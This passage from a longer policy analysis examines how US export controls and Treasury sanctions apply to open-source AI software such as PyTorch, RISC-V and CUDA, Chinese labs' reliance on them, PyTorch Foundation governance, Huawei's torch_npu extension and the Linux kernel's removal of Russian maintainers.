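These findings support only part of the case for openness. They concern models, not training software, and three companies chosen as examples can't show how common the practice is. The chairmen also consider the dependence a danger. They accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If they are right, some of what American companies gain from China originated in the United States. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban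 on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The chairmen thus want to compete with Chinese open models and keep them out of sensitive work, rather than end open publication. Similarly, a bill that was advancing in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). BIS has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its export rules, as Warner acknowledged. None of this protects joint projects with Chinese companies, but a broad restriction on open-source software would be hard to reconcile with a policy of getting more people to use American open models.

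### The RISC-V dispute

The longest public debate over whether exclusion would strengthen rivals concerns RISC-V, an instruction set. Every processor has an instruction set, which specifies how software controls the hardware. Chip designers usually license one from Intel or the British company Arm, and a government can block such licences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010 and published it for anyone to use. It is only a specification, so companies still have to design their own processors around it.

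The RISC-V Foundation was originally incorporated in the US state of Delaware. In 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, and decided to move to Switzerland after several foreign members raised concerns about possible US trade restrictions. Reuters broke the news in a story that the South China Morning Post ran as *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, took the move as a warning to the government. Slashdot's *RISC-V Foundation Moving To Switzerland Over Trade Curb Fears* quotes him as saying that companies have choices and "one choice is to go overseas".

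The Swiss organisation, RISC-V International, was formed in March 2020. Its *History of RISC-V* says that the United States had not restricted the standard and that the move "alleviates uncertainty going forward". The organisation denies having acted because of any one country or government, but CSIS writes that it moved to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. By either account, the prospect of restrictions was enough to make an American foundation leave the United States.

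Lawmakers began calling for restrictions in October 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, said that China was developing open-source chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions", according to Tech Wire Asia (2023). On 1 November a group of lawmakers from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary, proposing that Americans should need an export licence before working with China on RISC-V (House Select Committee on China, 2023). They noted that China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and that Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, was reportedly working with the technology. They accepted that open collaboration could significantly benefit American industry, but wanted to limit it to the United States and its allies.

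RISC-V International (2023) had already replied to the idea in October. It argued that its published standards contain no more information than the makers of proprietary instruction sets publish, and that companies share the specification but compete on the chips they build. It said restrictions would produce incompatible products and duplicated work, and would let foreign competitors "race ahead". The organisation has an interest in this conclusion because it depends on members from all these countries, but independent analysts reached a similar one.

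One of the fullest analyses came from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Because RISC-V International is Swiss, BIS can't stop it from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. The only clear option is to restrict Americans' participation. CSET expected the work to continue without them, while American start-ups might move abroad and larger companies might return to less suitable proprietary designs. As a precedent, it cited the 2019 controls on Huawei, which pushed American companies out of important telecommunications standards bodies and forced BIS to create an exemption, which it later widened. CSET added that specialised AI chips usually have their makers' own instruction sets, so RISC-V did not yet threaten the controls on those chips.

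The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argued that sanctions on RISC-V would be hard to apply because "no one controls it" (Export Compliance Daily, *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says*, 2024). This argument is less convincing for PyTorch because its foundation is in the United States.

The Commerce Department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the potential risks and would take care not to harm American companies in international groups working on the standard, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Warner was still asking for action on 30 September 2025, when he wrote to the head of BIS. He suggested using the agency's "deemed export" power, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign person can count as an export, for American companies that contribute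 to projects in which Chinese firms on the Entity List hold governance roles. He also asked BIS to identify important open-source organisations and advise American companies about taking part in them. He mentioned the PyTorch Foundation, which extended a dispute about chip design to the software for training models.

The dispute gives the claim about rivals only partial support. CSIS describes heavy Chinese investment in RISC-V, including local subsidies, a patent alliance of nine chip companies, and an Alibaba initiative to train 150,000 developers. But China was mainly trying to reduce its dependence on Intel and Arm, whose products are proprietary. The investment shows that restrictions on proprietary technology can make an open alternative more attractive, but not what Chinese companies would do if they were excluded from the open project itself. A specification like RISC-V is also much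 easier to maintain alone than a framework like PyTorch, which needs constant changes to support new chips and models.

### Updates, help and influence

Supporters of restrictions can accept almost everything their opponents say about copies. The lawmakers who wrote in 2023 wanted to stop American engineers from passing on their expertise, which a Chinese company can't download. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Serge Leef, who managed chip programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, raised a similar concern that RISC-V might let China "save 20 years of engineering".

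A copy saved last year would lack improvements such as those in the current version of DeepEP, which DeepSeek developed with NVIDIA's help. A lab with only that copy would have to work out such improvements itself, and it would have less influence on the main project.

Mitchell laid out reasoning that leads to such restrictions, without necessarily endorsing them. He was disturbed that such a combative stance could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The subtitle of his *Understanding “RISC-y Business”* (2023) describes the bargain as "trading chips progression for chips advantage", meaning that the United States would accept slower progress for everyone in return for a larger lead over China. Whether it would get that lead depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American help and how quickly they could replace it. Those who stress the benefits of collaboration often show that restrictions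 would do American companies some harm, but supporters of the bargain already concede this.

American companies that use Chinese models are in a similar position. Airbnb can keep the version of Qwen it has downloaded, but it has no guarantee that Alibaba will publish the next one. The House chairmen noted that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) doubts that China's most powerful models will remain free to download.

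## Whether US law reaches published software

Google could keep supplying Huawei with the open-source core of Android in 2019 because the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover most software that anyone can obtain. The same exclusion applies to PyTorch and was still in force in late 2026. The exclusion depends on how the owner distributes the software, so a lab's training system can combine components that the regulations do not cover with others that need a licence.

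### The published-software exclusion

BIS can require licences only for items and activities within its jurisdiction, which the regulations call "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that jurisdiction covers everything in the United States, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American technology. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes several kinds of information and software, including "published" software. An exporter has no obligations under the EAR if both the item and the activity fall outside it.

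Federal regulations treat software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a website open to everyone (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). PyTorch qualifies because its source code is publicly available on GitHub and its licence lets anyone redistribute it. The recipient's identity and purpose don't matter. In November 2026 BIS issued a large rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which amends this part of the regulations, but the agency's summary mentions no change to the exclusion.

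Software that a company keeps to itself is subject to the EAR, as is research code that the researchers decide not to publish. Code from basic research that they intend to publish is exempt even before it appears. According to BIS's *General Prohibitions*, an export that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if the regulations require one. Much ordinary commercial software falls into a catch-all category called EAR99, and American companies can usually sell it to Chinese customers without a licence.

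A project could lose the exclusion by restricting access to its software. If the PyTorch Foundation, worried about export law, let only approved users download new versions and forbade them to share their copies, those versions would no longer be available to the public without restrictions. They would then probably become subject to the EAR. This is an inference from the definition, but it gives a project's lawyers a reason to keep releases open to everyone.

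### What the Entity List changes

A listing greatly increases the number of items that need a licence. The requirement applies "to the extent specified" in each organisation's entry (BIS, *Control Policy*, 2023), and for many Chinese companies that means all items subject to the EAR. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing lab that develops large language models, and some of its affiliates on those terms. After that, an American company needed a licence to sell Zhipu even ordinary EAR99 software, and BIS would normally refuse one.

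Because the requirement covers only items subject to the EAR, it does not cover published software. Zhipu can keep downloading PyTorch, and an American can send Zhipu a copy.

For some listed companies, BIS has also extended its jurisdiction to certain products made abroad with American technology or software, but only if that technology or software is itself subject to the EAR and belongs to a category that BIS names. Designing a chip with published software therefore doesn't bring the chip under these rules, though designing it with the proprietary programs that most chip companies use might.

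The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. The suspension was due to end on 9 November, but BIS extended it in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the rule returns then, an unlisted lab with a listed majority owner would need licences for proprietary American software, but it could still download published code.

### Encryption code

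Encryption is the main exception to the exclusion. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and the rules still reflect some of that history. The EAR does not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but it does cover the same code in electronic form unless the code meets further conditions.

Open-source projects can now meet those conditions easily. Section 742.15(b) takes publicly available encryption source code out of the EAR, along with the compiled program if that is also publicly available. Projects once had to email BIS and the National Security Agency the web address of their code first. In March 2021 BIS dropped this requirement except for code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that are secret or proprietary, or that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

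These rules matter little for training a model. A framework mostly does arithmetic, and the tools that download packages use standard encryption to secure their connections. Under a related provision, foreign developers don't have to count published encryption source code that meets the conditions when they work out whether their own product contains enough controlled American content to be subject to the EAR.

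### Whether CUDA counts as published

Anyone can download CUDA for free, but NVIDIA's licence lets developers redistribute only certain parts, including the matrix library cuBLAS, and only inside an application that adds substantial functions of its own. Developers therefore may not post the whole toolkit on another site.

NVIDIA's free downloads would have fit an earlier definition of "published" better. Under that version of *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* in the Code of Federal Regulations, information was published when it became generally accessible to the interested public, for instance through media available free or for no more than the cost of copying and distribution. BIS replaced this wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The present definition depends on whether there are restrictions on passing the software on,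 rather than on its price, and NVIDIA's terms appear to impose such restrictions.

However, a lawyer could argue that "restrictions" in section 734.7 refers to secrecy or limits on who may read something, and that a free public download is therefore published even if users can't repost it. The section's definition of "published" also covers material that anyone can subscribe to, and newspapers and journals normally forbid subscribers to reprint articles. This part of the definition would make little sense if ordinary copyright disqualified a work.

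The argument is weaker for CUDA than for a newspaper, because NVIDIA adds contract terms to its copyright, including limits on how people use the parts they redistribute. NVIDIA's agreement also describes the software as subject to US export laws and requires users to comply with them. cuBLAS and the other closed parts of CUDA are probably not published, though this too is an inference. A company could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under section 734.3(d) it could not rely on that opinion as a ruling on whether the software is subject to the EAR.

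The distinction is easy to miss because the usual command for installing PyTorch on a Linux machine also downloads cuBLAS and several other NVIDIA libraries from PyPI. An engineer can thus receive both published software and software that is probably unpublished in one step, without visiting NVIDIA's website. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, is different because its open-source licence lets anyone redistribute it.

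### What Americans may do for a Chinese lab

Some controls apply to people's conduct instead of to goods or code. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires US persons to get a licence before they "support" chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere, nuclear or missile programmes in certain countries, or military-intelligence work in China and several other countries. US persons include American companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone in the United States. Support includes performing any service or contract that the person knows may assist such work. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

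This section has no general exemption for published software. In January 2021 BIS clarified in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the requirements apply even when the items are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer who installed PyTorch for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would therefore need a licence, even though the agency could have downloaded the program on its own.

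Another set of rules restricts American support for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. BIS expressly exempted published software from these restrictions, but specified that the exemption did not limit the weapons and military-intelligence rules. So the agency seems to have considered the difference between the two sets of rules and kept it.

Few AI labs are military-intelligence agencies, and the general rule requires knowledge. But section 744.6 also lets BIS notify individual Americans by letter that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" prohibited support. This is probably BIS's quickest way to stop an American company from helping a particular Chinese lab with open-source software, though BIS would have to connect the help to weapons or military intelligence. It is much less clear that such a letter could stop a project from posting code for everyone, since a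 public release is not a service performed for the lab.

In July 2024, BIS proposed in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) to extend these controls to cover support for military end users, military production and more intelligence agencies. A civilian lab that also worked for the Chinese armed forces would have been far more likely to fall under the proposed wording. BIS took comments until 27 September 2024, but section 744.6 did not include the change as of August 2026.

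General Prohibition 10 also forbids people to use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on applying this prohibition to China's own advanced chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS named several of Huawei's Ascend processors as chips likely made in violation of American rules. An American who logs into a Chinese lab's Ascend cluster to repair it takes a much greater legal risk than one who writes and publishes code for Ascend, which is still publishing software.

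### Four transactions with a listed lab

Suppose Zhipu downloads PyTorch, buys support for it from an American company, installs cuBLAS, and receives an unpublished patch from an American engineer. BIS has not published a ruling on these facts, so whether US law covers each act must be inferred from the regulations.

Zhipu can download PyTorch without an export licence. PyTorch is published, so it is outside the EAR, and Zhipu's place on the Entity List doesn't change that. This is true whether Zhipu gets the code from GitHub, a Chinese mirror or a colleague in Singapore.

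Whether US law restricts the support contract depends on what the American company does under it. The Entity List restricts transfers of items, and a service is not an item, so an engineer could explain the public documentation or advise Zhipu's staff about a published function. The company would need a licence if she sent a private diagnostic program, or unpublished technical information that the EAR counts as "technology". It would also have to avoid servicing NVIDIA chips that it knew had been supplied to Zhipu illegally, and consider whether its work could support weapons or military intelligence. BIS listed Zhipu for contributing to China's military modernisation. That broader accusation should concern the company's lawyers, but it doesn't by itself show that Zhipu works for a military-intelligence agency.

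Installing cuBLAS probably requires a licence, for the same reasons as the rest of CUDA. Getting it from a Chinese distributor would not change this, because American-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Beihang University's purchases of MATLAB through third parties show how hard the rule is to enforce.

Suppose the patch repairs a security flaw that PyTorch's maintainers have not yet announced. The patch is unpublished, even though PyTorch itself is published, so the engineer needs a licence to email it to Zhipu. BIS normally has a licence exception for corrections to lawfully exported software, but listed organisations generally can't use licence exceptions. Once the maintainers post the patch publicly, anyone can send it to Zhipu. The law would delay the repair by days or weeks, which could matter if attackers already knew about the flaw.

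A patch that Zhipu's engineers send to PyTorch raises fewer difficulties, because export rules mainly concern what leaves the United States. An American reviewer could still create a problem by privately sending back improved code. Section 734.7 protects some unpublished material sent to reviewers in the hope of publication, but it lists reviewers for journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications, not software maintainers. Reviewing the patch in public avoids this uncertainty.

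### Sanctions from the Treasury

Sanctions by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can go much further. When OFAC puts an organisation on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and stop nearly all dealings with it, including services. The same restrictions automatically apply to any company that a listed organisation owns at least half of, and unlike the BIS Affiliates Rule, this rule has not been suspended. Some Treasury lists are narrower. For example, the list the government added Huawei to in 2021 only bars Americans from investing in the listed companies' securities.

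If OFAC put Zhipu on its main sanctions list, an American company with a contract to support Zhipu would have to end it, even if the company's engineers only explained public documentation. NVIDIA could not give Zhipu cuBLAS. An open-source project would also have to consider whether accepting Zhipu's work, or giving its staff a role in the project, amounted to a prohibited exchange of services. Such concerns led Linux maintainers to remove several Russian colleagues in 2024.

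The code itself may have some protection from sanctions. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which doesn't let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs but not software, though the list is not exhaustive. OFAC's regulations typically deny this exemption to software that is subject to the EAR. Published software isn't subject to the EAR, so it has a reasonable claim to the exemption, particularly if it is source code that people can read.

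OFAC also generally excludes from the exemption any material that did not fully exist when the parties made their agreement, and substantial alterations made for the sanctioned party. A finished release of PyTorch could qualify, but a patch written at Zhipu's request probably could not. The exemption gives little protection to the continuing accounts and services through which people usually get code. The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service built on open-source programs, showed how hard it can be to separate code from the organisation behind it.

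| Transaction | Lab on the BIS Entity List | Lab on OFAC's main sanctions list |
|---|---|---|
| Download a public release of PyTorch | No licence needed | Possibly exempt as informational material |
| Buy American support for PyTorch | Licence needed for any private code or controlled information | Prohibited without Treasury permission |
| Install cuBLAS | Licence probably needed | Prohibited without Treasury permission |
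| Receive an unpublished patch from an American | Licence needed | Prohibited without Treasury permission |

OFAC can fine even unintentional violations, so an American project would have good reason to block more than the law clearly requires. A sanctions listing therefore threatens a lab's use of American services more than an Entity List designation does.

### How BIS treated model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's first rule on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a new category, 4E091, to control the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The rule did not control published weights or the weights of closed models less capable than the best open ones.

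BIS could have tried to control open weights by adding an exception to the definition of "published". It said that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks. That was a policy judgement, which a later administration could reverse if open models became more dangerous. The decision also shows that BIS saw little value in controlling a closed model when foreigners could download a better one, and the same reasoning applies to a training framework that Chinese labs already have.

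The category never had practical effect. Akin Gump reported that in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists category 4E091 among the provisions removed on 19 November.

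In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the American AI company Anthropic by letter not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic suspended access on 12 June. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

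Anthropic could obey the order by switching off access to the two models because it had not published their weights and ran them on servers it controlled or supervised. The PyTorch Foundation could not cut off access to versions that people had already downloaded, and it would have a legal defence that Anthropic lacked. But the order shows that a company can face sudden restrictions on its closed software even when no rule on that type of software is being enforced.

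### What narrowing the exclusion would take

BIS wrote the exclusion for published software as a regulation and can amend it. In section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), encryption was the only exception. In 2020 BIS added another for computer files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver, so posting such a file on the internet no longer takes it outside the EAR. BIS could add a similar exception for some AI training software.

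BIS could act quickly. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the agency pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it make such changes without first asking for public comments. The November rule on chips took effect the day it appeared, with comments due afterwards.

Writing a workable definition would take more thought, because the firearm exception covers files with one obvious purpose, whereas people use PyTorch for medical imaging, weather forecasting and teaching. BIS would also have to decide what counts as exporting code that is on a public website. If encryption source code is still controlled, posting it where foreigners can download it counts as an export unless the poster takes precautions, such as checking where users' computers are. If BIS applied that approach to training frameworks, GitHub and PyPI would have to block Chinese users or stop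 carrying the new versions.

A foreign developer could still republish a version obtained before the change. Because the code would be American, BIS might claim authority over further transfers, but it would have little power over a developer with no business in the United States. The EAR also exempts foreign-made software sent to China if controlled American software makes up no more than 25% of its value. A new Chinese fork of PyTorch would consist almost entirely of American code, but the value of that code would be hard to measure because the original is free.

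The 2018 Act does not let BIS control items that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. If a court decided that open-source code was informational material, BIS would probably need a new statute before it could restrict ordinary public releases. Congress could pass one, and some members have proposed much broader bans on AI exports to China. A statute would also make it clearer that Congress intended to cover open-source software, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

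The main precedents come from the dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley, and he sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licensing system was a prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking), and that it gave officials too much discretion. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

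Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way of exchanging ideas about programming. The decision is still binding precedent in the circuit's four states. However, the judges sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules on encryption. They accepted that national security could justify some restrictions, since code also makes computers do things.

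These cases would help someone challenging a rule against publishing PyTorch's source code. The government would have to explain how the rule protected national security when Chinese labs already had most of the code, and why it needed to restrict so many people who had nothing to do with China. The argument is weaker for model weights and for compiled programs such as cuBLAS, which people can't easily read, and weakest for paid help to a particular lab. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, but distinguished help coordinated with such groups from independent speech. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese AI labs are not terrorist groups, but the ruling suggests that the government could restrict services more easily than public releases.

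A lawsuit might also come too late to prevent disruption. Bernstein had been in court for almost five years when the government changed its encryption rules. If BIS restricted training software, an American foundation would have to comply while its case proceeded, unless a judge suspended the restriction. While it complied, Chinese developers would need another source for new releases.

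## What the PyTorch Foundation could withhold

No single organisation controls PyTorch. The PyTorch Foundation collects members' fees and manages the project's business. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit corporation in Oregon, which holds the trademarks through a subsidiary. A small group of engineers, most of them at American companies, decides what goes into the code. A Chinese company could lose a board seat, a role in the project or access to the official servers, depending on which of these groups acted.

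### From Meta to the Linux Foundation

Meta controlled PyTorch until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new foundation whose board included AMD, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025) sets out the stages in which Meta gave up its power. At first Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as the other companies' representatives combined, or about 55% of the total, so it could win any ordinary vote alone. For the year from September 2024 it had 0.8 times as many, or about 44%. Since 14 September 2025 it has had one vote, like every other representative.

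The current charter, in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, dates from January 2026. Each Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and appoints one board member. Gold members pay $150,000 and share one seat for every three companies. The board approves the budget, elects officers, runs the website and helps protect the brand. It can also replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if at least four-fifths of its members agree.

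In May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation added vLLM, a library for running finished models, and DeepSpeed, a library for splitting up training. Ray, which spreads AI work over many computers, followed on 22 October (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). By April 2026 the foundation had added Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model parameters. It also lists Helion, a language for writing kernels. A dispute with the foundation could therefore affect a Chinese company's work on several layers of software, not only the framework.

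### Control of the code, the name and the servers

The charter keeps the board out of technical management. The board cannot set the rules for contributors, change the licence or choose any maintainer except the lead. Under PyTorch's governance rules, module maintainers approve changes to their own parts of the code, and core maintainers can overrule them. These positions belong to individuals rather than companies, so that nobody can "buy their way into" technical decisions.

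In practice, Meta's employees have had a lot of influence. When Alban Desmaison of Meta and Piotr Bialecki of NVIDIA became core maintainers, five of the group's seven members worked at Meta, according to PyTorch's announcement. Core maintainers keep the role if they change jobs. Desmaison had become lead maintainer by June 2026 (PyTorch, 2026).

Contributors keep the copyright in their work, but the BSD licence does not require future versions to be open, so users depend on the project's policy of releasing all its code under open licences. The charter stops the board from changing that policy, but two-thirds of the board could amend the charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. PyTorch's openness therefore depends partly on rules that American organisations could change, although a closed version would also hurt most of the companies on the board.

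The Linux Foundation's trademark gives it the narrower power to decide who can market a version of the code under the PyTorch name. A Chinese group can publish its own version without that permission. Refusing permission could make it harder for the group to attract users, particularly abroad, but it would not stop a lab from training a model.

Control of the servers matters more from day to day. In May 2025 the core maintainers discussed a plan to transfer PyTorch's GitHub organisation, the account that contains its repositories, to the Linux Foundation that year. According to PyTorch's minutes, one of them, Nikita Shulga, thought the Linux Foundation was careless about whom it added to the repository and wanted core maintainers to remain administrators. Desmaison asked why his colleagues assumed the Linux Foundation "wouldn't go rogue", and they agreed that Shulga would draft a plan for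 emergency access. They were thinking about security, but an administrator could also remove Chinese engineers' access in minutes without changing the licence.

The project could also block Chinese users from the server that offers its official builds. This would cause some immediate inconvenience, since Huawei, for instance, tells users of its Ascend chips to download PyTorch from that server. But blocked users could get the same version from a mirror or compile the source code themselves.

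### Huawei's seat on the board

Three Chinese companies have seats on the PyTorch Foundation's board, and BIS has put two of them, Huawei and Cambricon, on the Entity List. Huawei joined the foundation as a top-tier member on 17 October 2023 (PyTorch Foundation, 2023), more than four years after BIS listed it, and still has a board seat (The Stack, September 2026, *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*). The third company, Alibaba Cloud, had joined by 27 May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*), though the foundation presented it as a new member in September, alongside the chipmaker Cambricon and the financial technology company Ant Group (Linux Foundation, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*). Cambricon has been on the Entity List since December 2022.

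Their membership appears to be lawful because the Entity List restricts only items covered by the EAR, which include neither votes nor published code. But an American company could need an export licence if it showed Huawei unpublished controlled technology in a private meeting. The board normally meets in private, and the PyTorch Foundation advertises "early access to technical deliverables in motion" as a membership benefit. The foundation can reduce the risk by keeping technical work public and limiting board meetings to business matters.

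The charter also gives Huawei some protection from its competitors. The board may exclude a member only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to everyone. It could hardly expel Huawei just because another chipmaker objected, but it could probably adopt a rule against members with whom Americans cannot legally do business.

If BIS adopted Senator Warner's proposal on deemed exports, Huawei's and Cambricon's seats on the board could create legal problems for every American member, and the simplest remedy might be to ask the two companies to leave.

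The foundation has reasons to resist. At its published rates, its Platinum and Gold members from China would pay a total of $1.2 million a year. The Linux Foundation also counts more than 250 organisations in China that contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, though this count does not measure how much code they write.

### How torch_npu connects Ascend to PyTorch

Huawei needs PyTorch to work well on its chips because most labs already write their models in it. It could have tried to put all its code into PyTorch itself, as AMD has done with much of its own. Instead, Huawei maintains a separate extension called torch_npu. An engineer who wants to multiply two matrices, x and y, on an Ascend chip would use it as follows:

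1. She installs CANN and the chip's driver, then the version of PyTorch for ordinary processors, and finally torch_npu.
2. Her program loads PyTorch, which searches for installed extensions, finds torch_npu and loads it too.
3. The extension registers Huawei's functions under PrivateUse1, a label that PyTorch reserves for chips outside its main code.
4. The program places x and y in the Ascend chip's memory, and PyTorch attaches that label to them.
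5. When the program asks for the product of x and y, a part of PyTorch called the dispatcher reads the label and calls Huawei's function. That function uses CANN to run the multiplication on the chip.

PyTorch needs a shared label because it cannot give every new chip its own. It represents these labels as bits in a single number, which typically has room for no more than 64. According to PyTorch's engineers, developers made more than 100 changes to PyTorch to turn PrivateUse1 from a placeholder into something chipmakers could use for training.

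The arrangement gives Huawei considerable independence. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* explains that this method lets chipmakers add hardware without changing the main code or waiting for its maintainers to review their work. Huawei's team keeps the main copy of torch_npu on GitCode, a Chinese site, and a mirror on GitHub, according to Ascend's *TorchNPU*.

Huawei said in September 2026 that Ascend had become the "first additional platform in PyTorch". PyTorch's *Additional Platforms Integration Guide* uses the term for a listing on the page where users choose an installation command, rather than for inclusion in the framework. The chipmaker still has to provide the software, documentation and support. Fred Li, who leads Huawei's open-source development for computing, said the company was still working towards native development, release and distribution.

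### If the interface changed or cooperation ended

Huawei's extension, torch_npu, works only with the matching version of PyTorch. Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026) requires PyTorch 2.14 and will not install alongside 2.15. The versions must match because torch_npu relies on many of PyTorch's internal functions, which change between versions. If a PyTorch developer renames one of them, the extension may no longer compile. A subtler change could let it run but return wrong results.

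PyTorch's own tests often miss such problems because most of them use ordinary processors and NVIDIA chips. A code change can therefore pass every required test and still break torch_npu. Developers created OpenReg, a simulated accelerator that runs on an ordinary processor, to catch more of these errors. The PyTorch document *OpenReg* describes the simulator as a way to keep PrivateUse1 stable. A public project also tests PyTorch daily with extensions for real chips, including Ascend.

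Huawei's release dates suggest how long the adaptation takes. The company took 125 days to get from its first test package for PyTorch 2.11 to a finished one, 74 days for version 2.12 and 64 for 2.13. It finished its package for 2.14 on 15 October 2026. PyTorch 2.15 came out on 28 October, according to PyTorch's *Announcements*, so Huawei was a version behind again within two weeks.

Labs can tolerate a delay of a few months because they do not need every new version immediately. On the day it finished 2.14, Huawei also updated its packages for five older versions. The oldest was 2.7.1, for which it released its first test package in June 2025. The *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide* for Twinkle, a training framework that runs on Ascend, still specifies 2.7.1.

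If cooperation ended, Huawei could still adapt its extension to each new public release. But its engineers would probably learn about problems later, and they could no longer fix them in the main code. They would have to work around each one in torch_npu or reapply their own changes to PyTorch with each new version. If the project stopped testing Ascend, more errors would reach Huawei's customers.

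PyTorch's maintainers could do more damage by removing PrivateUse1, but that would hurt American companies. Intel's Gaudi chips have also depended on an extension outside the main code, and other chipmakers use the same mechanism. The maintainers could try to block only Huawei, but the change would be easy to spot in public code, and Huawei's engineers could probably reverse it easily in a private copy.

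PyTorch's June 2026 list names only one maintainer for PrivateUse1, Jiawei Li. If he left and nobody replaced him, the mechanism could deteriorate without anyone deciding to exclude Huawei.

### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

The Linux Foundation has already dealt with sanctions in another of its projects, the Linux kernel. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen entries from its list of maintainers, most of them for people with Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the maintainers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepted the change within days.

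Other developers asked what the requirements were and what documents would satisfy them. Some submitted changes that would have restored the entries. Torvalds refused, blamed much of the protest on "Russian trolls" and pointed out that sanctions on Russia were not only American. He added that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression.

James Bottomley, another longstanding kernel developer, gave a fuller answer and apologised for how the project had handled the matter. According to his summary of the project's legal advice, developers could not be on the list of maintainers if their employer was on OFAC's main sanctions list, was subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or belonged to a company on that sanctions list. He explained that the project could not ignore American law because Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. He hoped that removing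 the names would satisfy the Treasury and that the project would not also have to remove code these developers had already written.

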